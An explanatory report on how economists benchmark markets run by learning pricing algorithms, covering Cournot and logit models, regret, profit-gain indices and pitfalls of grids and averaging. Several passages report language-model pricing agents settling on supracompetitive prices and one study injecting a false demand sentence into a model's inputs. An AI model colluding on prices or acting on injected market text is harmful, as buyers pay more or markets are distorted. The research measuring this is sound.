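# Judging markets run by learning algorithms: regret and distance from collusive, Nash and Walrasian benchmarks

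## The market models, the three benchmarks and the idea of regret

Algorithmic pricing means letting software set a firm's prices or the quantities it puts on sale. Some of this software follows rules that a person wrote, while some learns by trying different prices or quantities, recording what each one earned, and gradually choosing the more profitable ones more often. When several sellers in one market use learning programs, the programs may settle on prices higher than competing firms would normally charge, even though the firms have no agreement and the programs exchange no messages. Economists call this algorithmic collusion.

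By 2015, more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their prices, according to a count cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that consumers are suing station operators, including Walmart, Marathon Petroleum and BP, for allegedly using an AI pricing tool to inflate pump prices illegally. Separate programs that learn side by side pose a harder problem than a shared tool, because the firms may never have agreed to anything. In either case, judging whether prices are too high requires a standard of comparison.

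Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each lets a learning program choose its output. After a long run, the programs settle on a combined output of 21 units, which sell at a price of 19 each and cost 4 each to make. It is hard to judge from the price alone whether this market is competitive. The price is nearly five times cost, but even two fully informed firms that had never colluded would charge 16 in this market.

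Researchers usually calculate how much the firms would have produced if they had acted as a cartel, if each had independently pursued its own interest, and if each had ignored its own effect on the price. They then compare the actual result with these three benchmarks. Some also report regret, the difference between what the firms earned and what some alternative would have earned them. Both methods require a model of the market.

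### Firms that choose quantities and firms that choose prices

In Cournot competition, which goes back to the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot in 1838, firms choose quantities. They all bring their output to one market, and the price falls until buyers take the whole lot. The simplest version has the price fall in a straight line:

p = v − wQ

Here Q is the firms' joint output, v is the price at which demand falls to zero, and w is how much each extra unit lowers the price. Each unit costs c to make. *Modelling Cournot Games as Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Taywade, Harrison and Bagh, 2022) uses this form but does not let the price fall below zero. The two-firm market above has v = 40 and w = 1, so p = 40 − Q, and its unit cost is c = 4.

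When one firm produces an extra unit, it lowers the price of every unit on the market, including those its rivals sell. A firm maximizing only its own profit ignores its rivals' loss, while a cartel takes that loss into account.

In Bertrand competition firms choose prices, and buyers decide how much each firm sells. If the products are identical, everyone goes to the cheapest seller, so any price above cost invites a rival to go slightly lower. The classical prediction, as Zai and Berry (2026) recall in *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum*, is that prices fall all the way to marginal cost, even with few firms. Real competitors seldom lose every customer over a penny, and Calvano and colleagues therefore use products that differ. Their buyers split between the products according to a logit formula, which for two firms reads:

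share of firm 1 = e^((a − p1)/μ) / [ e^((a − p1)/μ) + e^((a − p2)/μ) + e^(a0/μ) ]

The letter a stands for the quality of the products, p1 and p2 for the two prices, and a0 for the appeal of buying neither. The parameter μ measures how different buyers find the products; as it approaches zero, they become perfect substitutes. In the baseline market of Calvano and colleagues, a is 2, a0 is 0, μ is 0.25 and each unit costs 1. If both firms charge 1.50, each gets 46.8 percent of potential buyers and 6.3 percent buy nothing. If firm 1 then raises its price to 1.60, its share drops to 37.1 percent, its rival's rises to 55.4 percent, and 7.5 percent buy nothing. A firm that raises its price loses some customers but far from all of them, so independent firms can hold prices above cost. In this market they end up charging about 47 percent above cost, and a cartel's markup would be roughly twice as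 large.

The choice between the two models changes the competitive benchmark. Zai and Berry analyse wireless providers, some of which share a radio band, first as firms that choose how many users to serve and then as firms that announce prices. Demand is the same in both models, and a cartel would set a price of one half in either. But when each firm acts independently in its own interest, the entrants on the shared band charge zero if they compete on price and a positive price if they compete on quantity. A judge who used the wrong model would therefore see collusion where there was none, or miss it.

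Both models are still used. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) runs its experiments in the logit market and in a linear Cournot market. *Institutional AI* (2026) studies collusion among language models in a Cournot model extended to several goods, citing the model's well-defined benchmarks and publicly observable outcomes.

### The three benchmarks

Suppose n equal firms face p = v − wQ and a unit cost of c.

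The collusive outcome is the output that makes the firms' joint profit as large as possible. Joint profit is (v − c − wQ)Q. One more unit brings in the margin, v − c − wQ, and costs the group wQ, because the price drops by w on all Q units. The cartel stops expanding where the two are equal:

Q = (v − c) / 2w

The Nash outcome is the one from which no firm could gain by changing only its own quantity. Consider a firm that makes q units while its rivals make R between them. An extra unit brings in the margin as before, but the firm counts the fall in price only on its own q units. It stops where v − c − w(q + R) = wq, which gives its best response, the quantity that earns it most against R:

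q = (v − c − wR) / 2w

When all n firms do this at once and produce the same amount, R equals (n − 1)q. Solving for q and multiplying by n gives joint output:

Q = n(v − c) / ((n + 1)w)

The Walrasian outcome, after the economist Léon Walras, is what happens when firms take the market price as given and disregard their own influence on it. A price-taking firm with constant costs would expand without limit if the price stood above cost, and would shut down if it stood below. Only p = c is consistent with a steady output, and so v − wQ = c, or:

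Q = (v − c) / w

*Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) defines both the Nash and Walrasian quantities as those at which no firm can earn more by choosing another quantity. The Nash definition takes into account how the firm's change would move the price, while the Walrasian definition holds the price fixed. The Walrasian outcome is more than a textbook limit, because firms that copy the highest-earning competitor tend to drift towards it.

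In the running duopoly, v − c is 36, and the formulas give:

| | Collusive | Nash | Walrasian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint output | 18 | 24 | 36 |
| Output per firm | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Price | 22 | 16 | 4 |
| Joint profit | 324 | 288 | 0 |
| Buyers' surplus | 162 | 288 | 648 |

Buyers' surplus is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. Moving from the Nash outcome to the collusive one adds 36 to joint profit but reduces buyers' surplus by 126, which is why competition authorities care about a shift that looks minor in the firms' accounts.

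Only the Nash benchmark depends on the number of firms. Collusive output is half of Walrasian output, while Nash output with n firms is n/(n + 1) of it, or two thirds for a duopoly and ten elevenths for ten firms. At the Nash outcome in this market, ten firms would jointly earn about 107, a third of the cartel's profit, but two firms would earn eight ninths of it. This small gap makes it hard to tell a duopoly's Nash outcome from collusion by profit. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, chose a curved demand function for their laboratory markets partly for that reason. In their duopoly, each firm earns 69 at the joint maximum, 40 at Nash and 10 at the Walrasian outcome.

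Taywade and colleagues, like others, write of a "collusive equilibrium", but the collusive outcome is not an equilibrium when firms play the game only once. Zai and Berry treat it as an upper bound for comparison and do not claim that rational firms would reach it. The term "competitive" is even more confusing. In much of the work on algorithms it means the Nash outcome, which in the running duopoly example is a price of four times cost, while elsewhere in economics it often means the Walrasian outcome. Here, "supracompetitive" means above Nash, whatever the cause.

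### Why the cartel unravels, and what can hold it together

Suppose the two firms agree to make 9 units each, so that each earns 162. The best response to a rival's 9 units is (36 − 9)/2, or 13.5. A firm that makes 13.5 pushes the price down to 17.5 but earns 182.25, while the firm that keeps to 9 earns only 121.5. Both firms can work this out, so if they meet only once, neither has any reason to stick to 9 and the agreement fails.

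Firms that meet again and again have a reason, provided that cheating today brings lower profits later. The bluntest arrangement is for each firm to produce 9 until somebody deviates and then to produce the Nash quantity, 12, for ever after. Economists call it a grim trigger. A cheat gains 20.25 once and then earns 144 instead of 162 in every later period, a loss of 18 each time. Whether this deters depends on the discount factor δ, the weight that a firm gives to profit one period from now relative to profit today. Loyalty pays if

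162 / (1 − δ) ≥ 182.25 + 144δ / (1 − δ)

which works out at δ ≥ 9/17, or about 0.53. Firms that value next period's money at more than 53 percent of today's can sustain the full cartel output in this way, without a contract.

Milder punishments can work too. Calvano and colleagues never saw a grim trigger among their programs. The programs answered a price cut with a short price war, then gradually returned to the old prices. The researchers think this is because programs that experiment will eventually deviate by accident, and with a grim trigger the first accident would trap both of them in a long punishment.

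People reach a similar outcome. Friedman and colleagues had human subjects play Cournot games for 1,200 periods of four seconds each, without telling them how profits depended on quantities. Output was highly competitive for about 50 periods. It then fell past the Nash level without settling there, and in duopolies it came close to the full cartel level. The subjects had not worked out their best responses, but many matched the other player's quantity, so they quickly punished increases in output and quickly forgave players who returned to restraint.

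### How the programs learn

The simplest learning program in this research is a bandit learner, named after a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic problem, in which the program picks one action, called an arm, from a fixed list each round and observes only that action's reward. It has to divide its time between exploration, which means trying actions that do not currently look best, and exploitation, which means using the one that does. In the market of Taywade and colleagues, every whole-number output is an arm and the reward is the period's profit. The firm doesn't need to know anything about demand, its rivals or even its own costs.

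Their main learning rule is epsilon-greedy. The program tracks the average profit each quantity has earned so far. Each round, it picks a quantity at random with a small probability ε, which they set at 0.1, and otherwise picks the quantity with the highest average. It then updates the average for the quantity it picked.

In a textbook bandit problem, each arm's reward comes from a fixed distribution. This is not true in a market while rivals are also learning. In the running duopoly example, a firm that makes 12 units earns 216 when its rival makes 6, 144 when the rival makes 12, and 72 when the rival makes 18. The average profit a program has stored for "12 units" therefore depends partly on how much its rival made in the past.

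Q-learning goes further in that it can look ahead and can react to circumstances. The program keeps a table with one entry for every combination of a situation s and an action a. The entry, Q(s, a), estimates the long-run value of taking that action in that situation. After each period the program revises the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × best Q in the next situation]

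The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets, and δ is again the discount factor. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, an old entry of 2,900, a profit of 162 and a best next entry of 3,000 give a new entry of 0.85 × 2,900 + 0.15 × (162 + 0.95 × 3,000), or about 2,917. The method is slow because it updates only one cell per period. Calvano and colleagues combined it with epsilon-greedy exploration that fades over time, and their runs typically took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle.

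Whether the program can punish a rival depends on how a "situation" is defined. With one period of memory, the situation is the pair of prices that the two firms charged last time. If each firm has fifteen possible prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 table entries, and the program can learn to respond differently to a rival that has held its price and one that has just cut it. Without memory there is only one situation, so the program has a single highest-valued action at any moment and cannot make it depend on what the rival did. If δ is also zero, the rule becomes a running average of profits that gives more weight to recent ones, and the Q-learner is in effect a bandit.

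This makes an early result in *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2008) puzzling. Q-learning firms generally came to restrict output, though seldom all the way to the cartel level, in settings with no punishment mechanism. The paper calls this collusion. Calvano and colleagues object that without a scheme of reward and punishment, the firms may simply have failed to learn the best strategy. An output near 18 in the running duopoly is consistent with either explanation, because comparing output with a benchmark doesn't show why the firms produced that amount.

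### Regret

When a single learner faces fixed odds, one arm is best on average. Slivkins defines regret as what that arm would have yielded over all the rounds, minus the expected yield of the arms the learner chose. As a good learner stops choosing bad arms, its regret grows more and more slowly.

In a market, no action is best on average regardless of what the other firms do, so researchers have to choose a benchmark for regret. Xu and Zhao (2020), in *Distributed No-Regret Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, define regret as the cumulative loss against a benchmark policy and note that different benchmark policies give different regrets. Taywade and colleagues concluded that they could not calculate regret firm by firm in the usual way, because each firm's best action kept shifting as the others learned. They instead measured the whole market against the profit of a cartel, which this report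 calls cartel regret. Own-action regret is what one firm lost by not playing something better, holding its rivals' actions fixed. The better alternative may be a best response each period, the best single action in hindsight (external regret), or a rule that swaps each action for another (swap regret).

These measures can rank outcomes in the same market in opposite orders. If the example duopoly is at the Nash outcome, cartel regret grows by 36 every period, but neither firm has any own-action regret because each is already playing its best response. If the duopoly is at the collusive outcome, cartel regret is zero, but each firm's own-action regret grows by 20.25 per period, the extra profit it could earn by switching to 13.5 units. Buyers pay less at the Nash outcome, so low own-action regret is good for them here and low cartel regret is bad.

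Even own-action regret assumes that the rival would have carried on regardless. Over ten periods in which both firms made 9 units, one firm would have earned 202.5 more by making 13.5 throughout if its rival had stayed at 9. If the rival had answered with the grim trigger, the firm would have earned 182.25 in the first period and at most 144 in each of the other nine, at least 141.75 less in total than by keeping to the agreement. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes a measure that includes such reactions in the comparison. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that minimizing this kind of regret can be incompatible with minimizing external regret, which ignores reactions. Against some opponents, play whose average external regret shrinks to zero keeps losing a fixed amount per period once reactions are counted, and the reverse also happens.

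## Computing the benchmarks for the market actually simulated

The formulas for the running duopoly assume that firms can choose any quantity, have the same unit cost and have no capacity limits. Simulated markets often break at least one of these assumptions, and a researcher who still uses the textbook benchmark can then miss collusion or find it where there is none. The researcher therefore needs to calculate benchmarks for the game the programs actually play, including the exact list of prices they can choose from.

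### Solving the logit market

Many pricing studies reuse the logit market of Calvano and colleagues, in which buyers split between two slightly different products or buy nothing. No simple formula gives its benchmark prices, but Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives the conditions they must satisfy. A firm that raises its price earns more from each remaining customer and loses the others. If s is the firm's share of potential buyers, the two effects balance at the Nash outcome when

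p = c + μ / (1 − s)

A cartel raises both prices together, so its customers have nowhere to go except out of the market. Fewer leave, and the balance comes at a higher price:

p = c + μ / (1 − 2s)

Since s itself depends on the price, a computer has to search for the price that makes both sides equal. With a unit cost of 1, the Nash price is 1.473 and the collusive price is 1.925. Studies of price-setting firms usually call the second one the monopoly price, because a single owner of both firms would charge it. Per hundred potential buyers, each firm earns 22.30 at Nash and 33.75 at the collusive price, as *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports. The usual measure of where a market lies between the two is the profit gain:

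Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (collusive profit − Nash profit)

It is 0 at Nash and 1 at the collusive outcome.

Benchmarks take more computing when demand is more complicated. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, uses nested logit demand, which sorts products into groups of close substitutes. To find the Nash prices, Tian starts from random prices and lets each firm repeatedly switch to its best response until the prices stop moving. This finds one equilibrium, but there may be others, so the search is worth repeating from several starting points. Tian's market also changes gradually as buyers become more or less sensitive to price, so the benchmarks have to change with it.

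### Prices and quantities on a grid

Q-learning requires a finite list of actions. Calvano and colleagues use fifteen equally spaced prices, from a little below the Nash price to equally far above the collusive one. In the standard market, they run from 1.428 to 1.970 in steps of about 0.039. The exact Nash price falls between two adjacent prices on the list, 1.466 and 1.505. The profit gain is about −2 percent if both firms charge 1.466 and about 12 percent if both charge 1.505.

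Calvano and colleagues present the two figures as the effect of rounding the Nash price down or up, but each pair of prices is also a Nash equilibrium of the fifteen-price game. A firm whose rival charges 1.505 earns 23.63 per hundred potential buyers by charging the same, 23.62 by dropping to 1.466, and less at any other price on the grid. Two firms can therefore show a profit gain of 12 percent without colluding or making a mistake. The grid has little effect on the collusive benchmark. The grid price nearest the collusive price, 1.931, still gives a profit gain above 99.9 percent, because joint profit changes very little around its peak.

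The grid also limits theoretical guarantees. Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* that a broad class of learners ends up within two grid steps of the Nash price. On this grid, that range extends to 1.544, a price at which two firms would have a profit gain of 25 percent.

A better grid can avoid much of this. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) divides the distance between the Nash and collusive prices into equal steps, so that the grid can include both. If the standard market used steps of one thirteenth of that distance and included the Nash price, that would be the only price both firms could charge without either gaining by changing its own.

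Whole-number quantities cause the same trouble. Suppose four firms instead of two compete in the running market, with p = 40 − Q and a unit cost of 4. If they can choose any quantity, each makes 7.2 units at the Nash outcome, for a joint output of 28.8 and a joint profit of 207.4. If they can only choose whole numbers, the Nash equilibria have joint outputs of 28 and 29. At 28, every firm makes 7 units. A firm that moved to 8 would sell one more unit at a price one lower and earn the same profit, so it has no reason to change. Joint profit is 224 at an output of 28 and 203 at 29. Measured against the unrestricted Nash profit, the profit gain is 14 percent at an output of 28 and −4 percent at 29.

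### Changes in who competes and how

Garra's study shows how to recalculate the benchmarks when an experiment changes the market. Two language models set prices, and one treatment adds a third seller that picks a random price between about 1.43 and 1.52 each period. Garra solves for the price at which each model would be responding best to the other and to the newcomer's average effect, which gives a Nash price of 1.389 and a collusive price of 1.563 for the two models. The duopoly benchmarks no longer apply because the newcomer takes customers from both models and reduces what they can charge. The Nash price for three profit-maximizing sellers, about 1.370, would also be wrong because the newcomer doesn't respond to anything. A price of 1.45, for example, is slightly below Nash in the original duopoly but about a third of the way from Nash to collusion once the third seller has entered.

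Sometimes even the order of the benchmarks changes. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), sellers set prices and bid for advertising. The fully collusive price is above the competitive price when one of the model's parameters is low and below it when that parameter is high. Presumably colluding sellers also stop outbidding each other for advertisements, which lowers the costs their prices have to cover. In a market like this, a price below Nash doesn't rule out collusion, so the researcher also has to look at bids and profits.

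### Firms with unequal costs

Suppose the two firms in the running duopoly have unit costs of 1 and 5. At the Nash outcome, the lower-cost firm makes 14.3 units and earns a profit of 205.4, while the higher-cost firm makes 10.3 units and earns 106.8. Their joint profit is 312.2.

Joint profit is highest, at 380.25, when the higher-cost firm shuts down and the other makes 19.5 units, because each unit costs 4 more at the higher-cost firm. The higher-cost firm would accept this only if the other paid it at least 106.8. A human cartel might arrange such a payment, but two programs that can only choose quantities cannot. They could therefore reach the joint maximum, the usual benchmark, only if one of them produced nothing and received no payment.

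One fairer benchmark is the highest joint profit that leaves neither firm worse off than at Nash. Another is the highest joint profit that raises both firms' profits by the same percentage, which in this market is about 12 percent. The last column of the table shows how the choice of benchmark affects the verdict on a market whose joint profit is 340.

| Collusive benchmark | Outputs of cheaper and dearer firm | Joint profit | Profit gain if the market earns 340 |
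|---|---|---|---|
| Joint maximum, with side payments | 19.5 and 0 | 380.25 | 0.41 |
| Neither firm worse off than at Nash | 12.1 and 6.5 | 353.4 | 0.67 |
| Equal percentage gains | 11.3 and 7.3 | 350.2 | 0.73 |

*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) cites earlier work on fairer divisions by Osborne and Pitchik and by Fischer and Normann, but keeps the plain joint maximum because none of the alternatives can exceed it. This is reasonable for an upper bound, but it makes collusion between unequal firms look weaker than it is, so a study that uses it should also report a fairer benchmark.

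Calculating the profit gain separately for each firm, as Wu and Zeevi do, can produce worse errors. They assume that every seller earns more at the collusive outcome than at Nash, but in the example the higher-cost firm earns 106.8 at Nash and nothing at the joint maximum. If its profit rose to 120, the formula would give (120 − 106.8) / (0 − 106.8), or −0.12, so a gain would appear as a loss.

Calvano and colleagues encountered the problem of side payments in their experiments. When they cut one firm's cost from 1 to 0.25 and left the other's at 1, the average profit gain fell from 85 to 71 percent. Maximizing joint profit would have required the less efficient firm to shrink, but it gained more from the high prices than its rival did, relative to what each would have earned at Nash. They conclude that unequal costs led the programs to coordinate on something other than the joint maximum,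 rather than making it harder for them to coordinate.

An average can also hide uneven gains between firms. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) combines the firms' profit gains by averaging their square roots and squaring the result. Two firms with gains of 0.1 each score 0.1, while gains of 0 and 0.2 score only 0.05, although the ordinary average is 0.1 in both cases. This lowers the score of a market where one firm gets all the gain, but it doesn't correct an unsuitable collusive benchmark.

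### Collusive benchmarks that are missing or out of reach

A finite collusive price may not exist. Nisan and Zerah point out that if buyers in the logit market cannot choose to buy nothing, two firms charging equal prices split the whole market however much they charge. Raising both prices together then always increases joint profit, so the collusive price is infinite. The Nash price is still finite, because either firm can lose customers to the other. With the standard cost and μ, it is 1.50.

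On a grid, the highest allowed price then serves as the collusive benchmark, and the researcher chooses that price. Suppose both firms charge 1.75. Their profit gain is 0.5 if the grid stops at 2 and 0.07 if it stops at 5, although their behaviour and the harm to buyers are the same. In this case it is better to report the increase over Nash profit in money or as a percentage.

Linear demand for differentiated products also needs a check. A firm's own-price effect is the number of customers it loses when its price rises by one unit, and its cross-price effect is the number it gains when its rival's price rises by one unit. For two sellers, Wu and Zeevi's condition for a unique joint maximum requires four times the product of the own-price effects to exceed the square of the sum of the cross-price effects.

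In other markets the collusive outcome exists but the firms cannot sustain it. In the running duopoly, with equal costs of 4, a grim trigger supports the full cartel output only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.53. Below that level the same threat supports a smaller cut in output. If each firm makes 12 − x units instead of the Nash quantity of 12, the largest cut that neither has a reason to abandon is

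x = 48δ / (9 − δ)

At δ = 0.3 this is about 1.66. Each firm then makes 10.3 units, joint profit is 316.8, and the profit gain is 0.80. Two impatient firms that collude as much as this threat allows therefore have a profit gain well below 1, although a harsher punishment might sustain more collusion. Calvano and colleagues put the threshold in the standard logit market at about 0.40, and their programs use a discount factor of 0.95. However patient they are, programs with no memory cannot punish a rival, so for them the collusive outcome is only an upper bound on profit.

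### Markets without a single Nash point

The lower end of the scale can be just as uncertain. Siegieda (2026) studies a duopoly in which Q-learning firms take turns to set prices. Games of this kind can have several Markov-perfect equilibria, in which each firm's move depends only on the current state of the market, so there is no single competitive price. Siegieda sorted the simulations by the prices they settled on. Some reached the monopoly price, others reached a lower fixed price, and in a third group the firms undercut each other in cycles, although their average price was still supracompetitive. In the baseline, a minority of runs reached the monopoly price, which an average over all the runs would not have revealed.

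When firms have limited capacity, there may be no fixed Nash price. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares three markets that each need their own benchmarks: a standard Bertrand market, a logit market, and a Bertrand-Edgeworth market, in which firms set prices but can each serve only a limited number of customers.

To see why, suppose the two firms in the running duopoly sell identical products and compete on price, but neither can make more than 18 units. If both charge their unit cost of 4, each sells all 18 units and makes no profit. One of them could raise its price to 13. Its rival can serve only 18 buyers, and if those are the buyers willing to pay the most, 9 others will still pay 13, giving the firm a profit of 81. So a price equal to cost is not an equilibrium. No higher common price is an equilibrium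 either, because each firm would have spare capacity and could sell more by charging slightly less than the other.

In equilibrium, both firms pick prices at random between 8.5 and 13, with lower prices more likely. Each earns 81 on average, for a joint profit of 162. A researcher who ignored the capacity limits would put Nash profit at zero and collusive profit at 324, and would find a profit gain of 0.5 in a perfectly competitive duopoly.

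Limited inventory raises a similar problem over time. A firm with a fixed number of seats to sell before a flight has to consider how today's price affects how many seats it will have left tomorrow. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* therefore defines both benchmarks over a whole selling period. At the Nash benchmark, no firm can increase its expected profit for the period by changing its own pricing plan.

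### Random play as a fourth benchmark

Programs may choose prices at random before they have learned anything, as those of Calvano and colleagues do. Their price grid extends equally far beyond the Nash and collusive prices, so the average random price lies exactly halfway between the two. The average profit gain over all 225 possible pairs of prices is also about 0.50. Trained programs in the main experiment reach 0.85, but the choice of grid accounts for more than half of that distance from Nash.

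A slightly less naive baseline gives a lower profit gain. Calvano and colleagues initialize each program's table with the profits it would earn against a rival that sets prices at random. The best price against such a rival is 1.58. If both firms charged it, their profit gain would be 0.38, again without having learned anything about each other.

Both numbers depend on the price grid as well as the logit market. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) uses the same costs and demand but spaces its fifteen prices from 1.00 to 2.10. The seventh is 1.471, very close to the Nash price, so this grid has almost no rounding problem. Random play on it gives an average price of 1.55, about 17 percent of the way from Nash to collusion, but a profit gain of −0.43. Profits are poor because the grid includes many prices close to cost, and a firm that charges one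 of them takes most of the customers while earning little on each. The trained programs in that study charge 1.646 on average, 38 percent of the way from Nash to collusion. This is well above the average for random pricing on their own grid, but it would be below the average for random pricing on the grid of Calvano and colleagues.

Average quantities can also match the cartel's when profits do not. If both firms in the running duopoly example choose whole-number outputs from 0 to 18 at random, their joint output averages 18, the same as the cartel's. Their joint profit averages only 264, less than the Nash profit of 288, because output varies widely from period to period.

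Random play shows how high a score the grid can produce without learning or strategy, but it does not by itself explain what trained programs do. On the standard grid, Calvano and colleagues' memoryless programs also began with random prices, yet ended with profit gains only slightly above what the grid alone could produce. Programs that put a weight of only 0.35 on the next period's profit ended with a profit gain of 16 percent. If high prices were left over from the random phase, these programs should have kept them too.

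Random play is the wrong baseline for some programs. The language models in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* can set any price, so there is no list of prices to average over. Their instructions include a made-up first round with prices within 0.05 of Nash, so the natural baseline is the profit at those prices.

### What a study should report about its benchmarks

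- The demand function, each firm's costs and capacity, whether buyers can leave the market, and every price or quantity the programs could choose.
- All the one-shot Nash equilibria found on that grid, how the researchers searched for them, and the profit gain at each.
- Which collusive benchmark the study uses, whether it requires side payments, and how patient the firms must be to sustain it.
- Prices or quantities as well as profits at each benchmark, firm by firm if the firms differ.
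- The profit gain from random play on the same grid, and from the programs' actual starting point if that is different.

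## Placing an outcome between the benchmarks

In the running duopoly example, the two programs settled on a joint output of 21 units at a price of 19. Nash output is 24 and collusive output is 18, so the outcome is halfway from Nash to collusion by output. Their joint profit is 21 × 15, or 315. Nash profit is 288 and collusive profit is 324, so the profit gain is 27/36, or 0.75. Researchers use both kinds of measure, sometimes under the same name.

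The output index is

x = (Nash output − actual output) / (Nash output − collusive output)

The corresponding price index is the actual price minus the Nash price, divided by the collusive price minus the Nash price. When demand is a straight line and the products are identical, every extra unit lowers the price by the same amount, so the two indices always agree, and here both are 0.5.

### Why profit runs ahead of output

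In the linear Cournot market, joint profit, (v − c − wQ)Q, traces an upside-down parabola that peaks at the collusive output, Q_C, so it can also be written as

joint profit = collusive profit − w(Q − Q_C)²

At the Nash output, Q_N, the firms fall short of the peak by w(Q_N − Q_C)². Once they have gone a share x of the way to the collusive output, the distance left is (1 − x) of what it was, and the shortfall left is (1 − x)² of what it was. The profit gain is the part of the shortfall they have made up:

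Δ = 1 − (1 − x)²

Moving the first tenth of the way from Nash to collusion adds 19 percent of the available profit, and the last tenth adds only 1 percent. The formula holds for any number of firms with the same constant cost. It isn't exact in the logit market, but the curve has much the same shape. Two firms that charge a price halfway between Nash and collusion there have a profit gain of 0.71.

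| Joint output | Price | Joint profit | Output index | Profit gain | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 (Walrasian) | 4 | 0 | −2 | −8 | 648 |
| 24 (Nash) | 16 | 288 | 0 | 0 | 288 |
| 21 | 19 | 315 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 220.5 |
| 18 (collusive) | 22 | 324 | 1 | 1 | 162 |
| 15 | 25 | 315 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 112.5 |
| 12 | 28 | 288 | 2 | 0 | 72 |

The output index is the better guide to how much buyers are harmed. At 21 units, buyers have lost 67.5 of the 126 that a full cartel would cost them, or 54 percent, which is close to the output index and well below the profit gain. The profit gain is an even worse measure of harm when output falls below the collusive level. At a price of 28, buyers lose far more than they would under a cartel, but the firms earn exactly their Nash profit, so the profit gain is zero.

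### One symbol for two measures

Two 2026 studies of language models use the standard logit duopoly (Nash price 1.473, collusive price 1.925), and both call their measure Δ. Garra calculates Δ from prices. In one condition, where the models were told not to take actions that undermine profitability, the average price was 1.730 and Δ was 0.569. Two firms that steadily charged 1.730 would have a profit gain of 0.78.

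*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* calculates Δ from profits. Two copies of a small reasoning model, told only to maximize profit, charged 1.669 on average and had a Δ of 0.442. When the researchers also told the models to avoid collusion, Δ fell to 0.188, but the average price rose to 1.900. By Garra's definition, the instruction would have raised Δ from 0.43 to 0.94. The paper calls the lower profit gain a red herring because buyers paid more even though the firms earned less.

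Prices can also rise far above the collusive level. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee 2026), cheap models from four providers set prices in a four-firm logit market, where the Nash price is 1.33 and the collusive price is 2.05. When all four sellers ran the same small GPT model, the average price was 2.62, which gives a price index of 1.78 and a profit gain of −0.15. Buyers were worse off than under a cartel, but anyone who saw only the profit gain would mistake this for fierce competition.

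Lee therefore also sorts the runs into categories, with separate ones for average prices more than 0.30 above the collusive price and for average prices below cost. Fourteen of the 20 GPT runs were overpriced and two were below cost. The simplest remedy is to report a price or output index next to every profit gain. If the price index is above 1, a low profit gain doesn't mean that buyers benefit.

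### Averaging over runs and periods

Suppose a researcher simulates the duopoly from the running example twice, and the programs settle on a joint output of 12 in one run and 24 in the other. Both runs earn 288, so average profit equals the Nash profit, and neither run is near the cartel's result. Yet average output is 18, which looks like full collusion.

The formula for Δ shows how large this error is in general. Averaged over runs or periods,

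average Δ = 1 − (1 − average x)² − variance of x

In the example, x is 2 in one run and 0 in the other, so its average is 1, its variance is 1, and the average profit gain is 0. As long as the benchmarks stay fixed, the profit gain of the average profit equals the average of the profit gains. Inferring profit from average prices or outputs, however, can be misleading.

Price variation explains the strange figures in *Collusion Risks*. Two firms that held a steady price of 1.900 would have a profit gain above 0.99, so prices must have varied a great deal between firms, periods or runs to produce the reported 0.188. Prices also varied somewhat in the default condition, where a steady price of 1.669 would give a profit gain of 0.63 rather than the reported 0.442.

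Exploration has the same effect. Suppose both programs in the running duopoly have learned to make 9 units, each one's share of the cartel output, but each still picks a whole number from 0 to 18 at random a tenth of the time. Joint output still averages 18, but the profit gain is only 0.83.

Averages of profit also have a weakness, because the scale extends much further below zero than above it. In the running duopoly example, profit gain cannot exceed 1, but it is −8 at the Walrasian outcome. Eight fully collusive runs and one Walrasian run therefore have an average profit gain of zero.

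The profit gain is less extreme in the logit duopoly, at about −1.95 when both firms price at cost, but it can fall further if firms sell below cost. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, inserted a sentence about stagnating demand into the market information given to one of two pricing models, although demand in the simulation never changed. With Google's Gemma-9B, the profit gain fell from −0.151 to −3.838, so the two firms lost money on average. When profit gains are averaged across runs, one run at −3.838 would offset almost four fully collusive runs.

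Medians help, but only if the runs form a single cluster. In Lee's markets with four DeepSeek sellers, the mean profit gain was 0.24 and the median 0.13. Half the runs settled at prices between 1.21 and 1.43, near or below Nash, and the other half between 1.6 and 2.2, so neither number describes a typical market. In the Gemini markets, four of 20 runs froze at a price of 3.00, which pulled the mean down to 0.72 although the median was 0.87. It is better to plot every run, or at least to count how many ended near each benchmark.

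Small samples make this worse. Lee collected the runs in two batches of ten, on consecutive days and under identical settings. In markets with two Gemini and two GPT sellers, the mean profit gain was 0.05 in the first batch and 0.65 in the second. A researcher who had stopped after the first day would have reported a nearly competitive market. Lee could not rule out that a provider had changed its model overnight, and declined to interpret this market. Garra has only seven runs per condition and therefore calls the estimates exploratory.

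Measuring more periods per run does not make up for having too few runs. Lee found that 75 to 99 percent of the variation in profit gain was between runs, so 50 periods from one run are closer to one independent observation than to 50.

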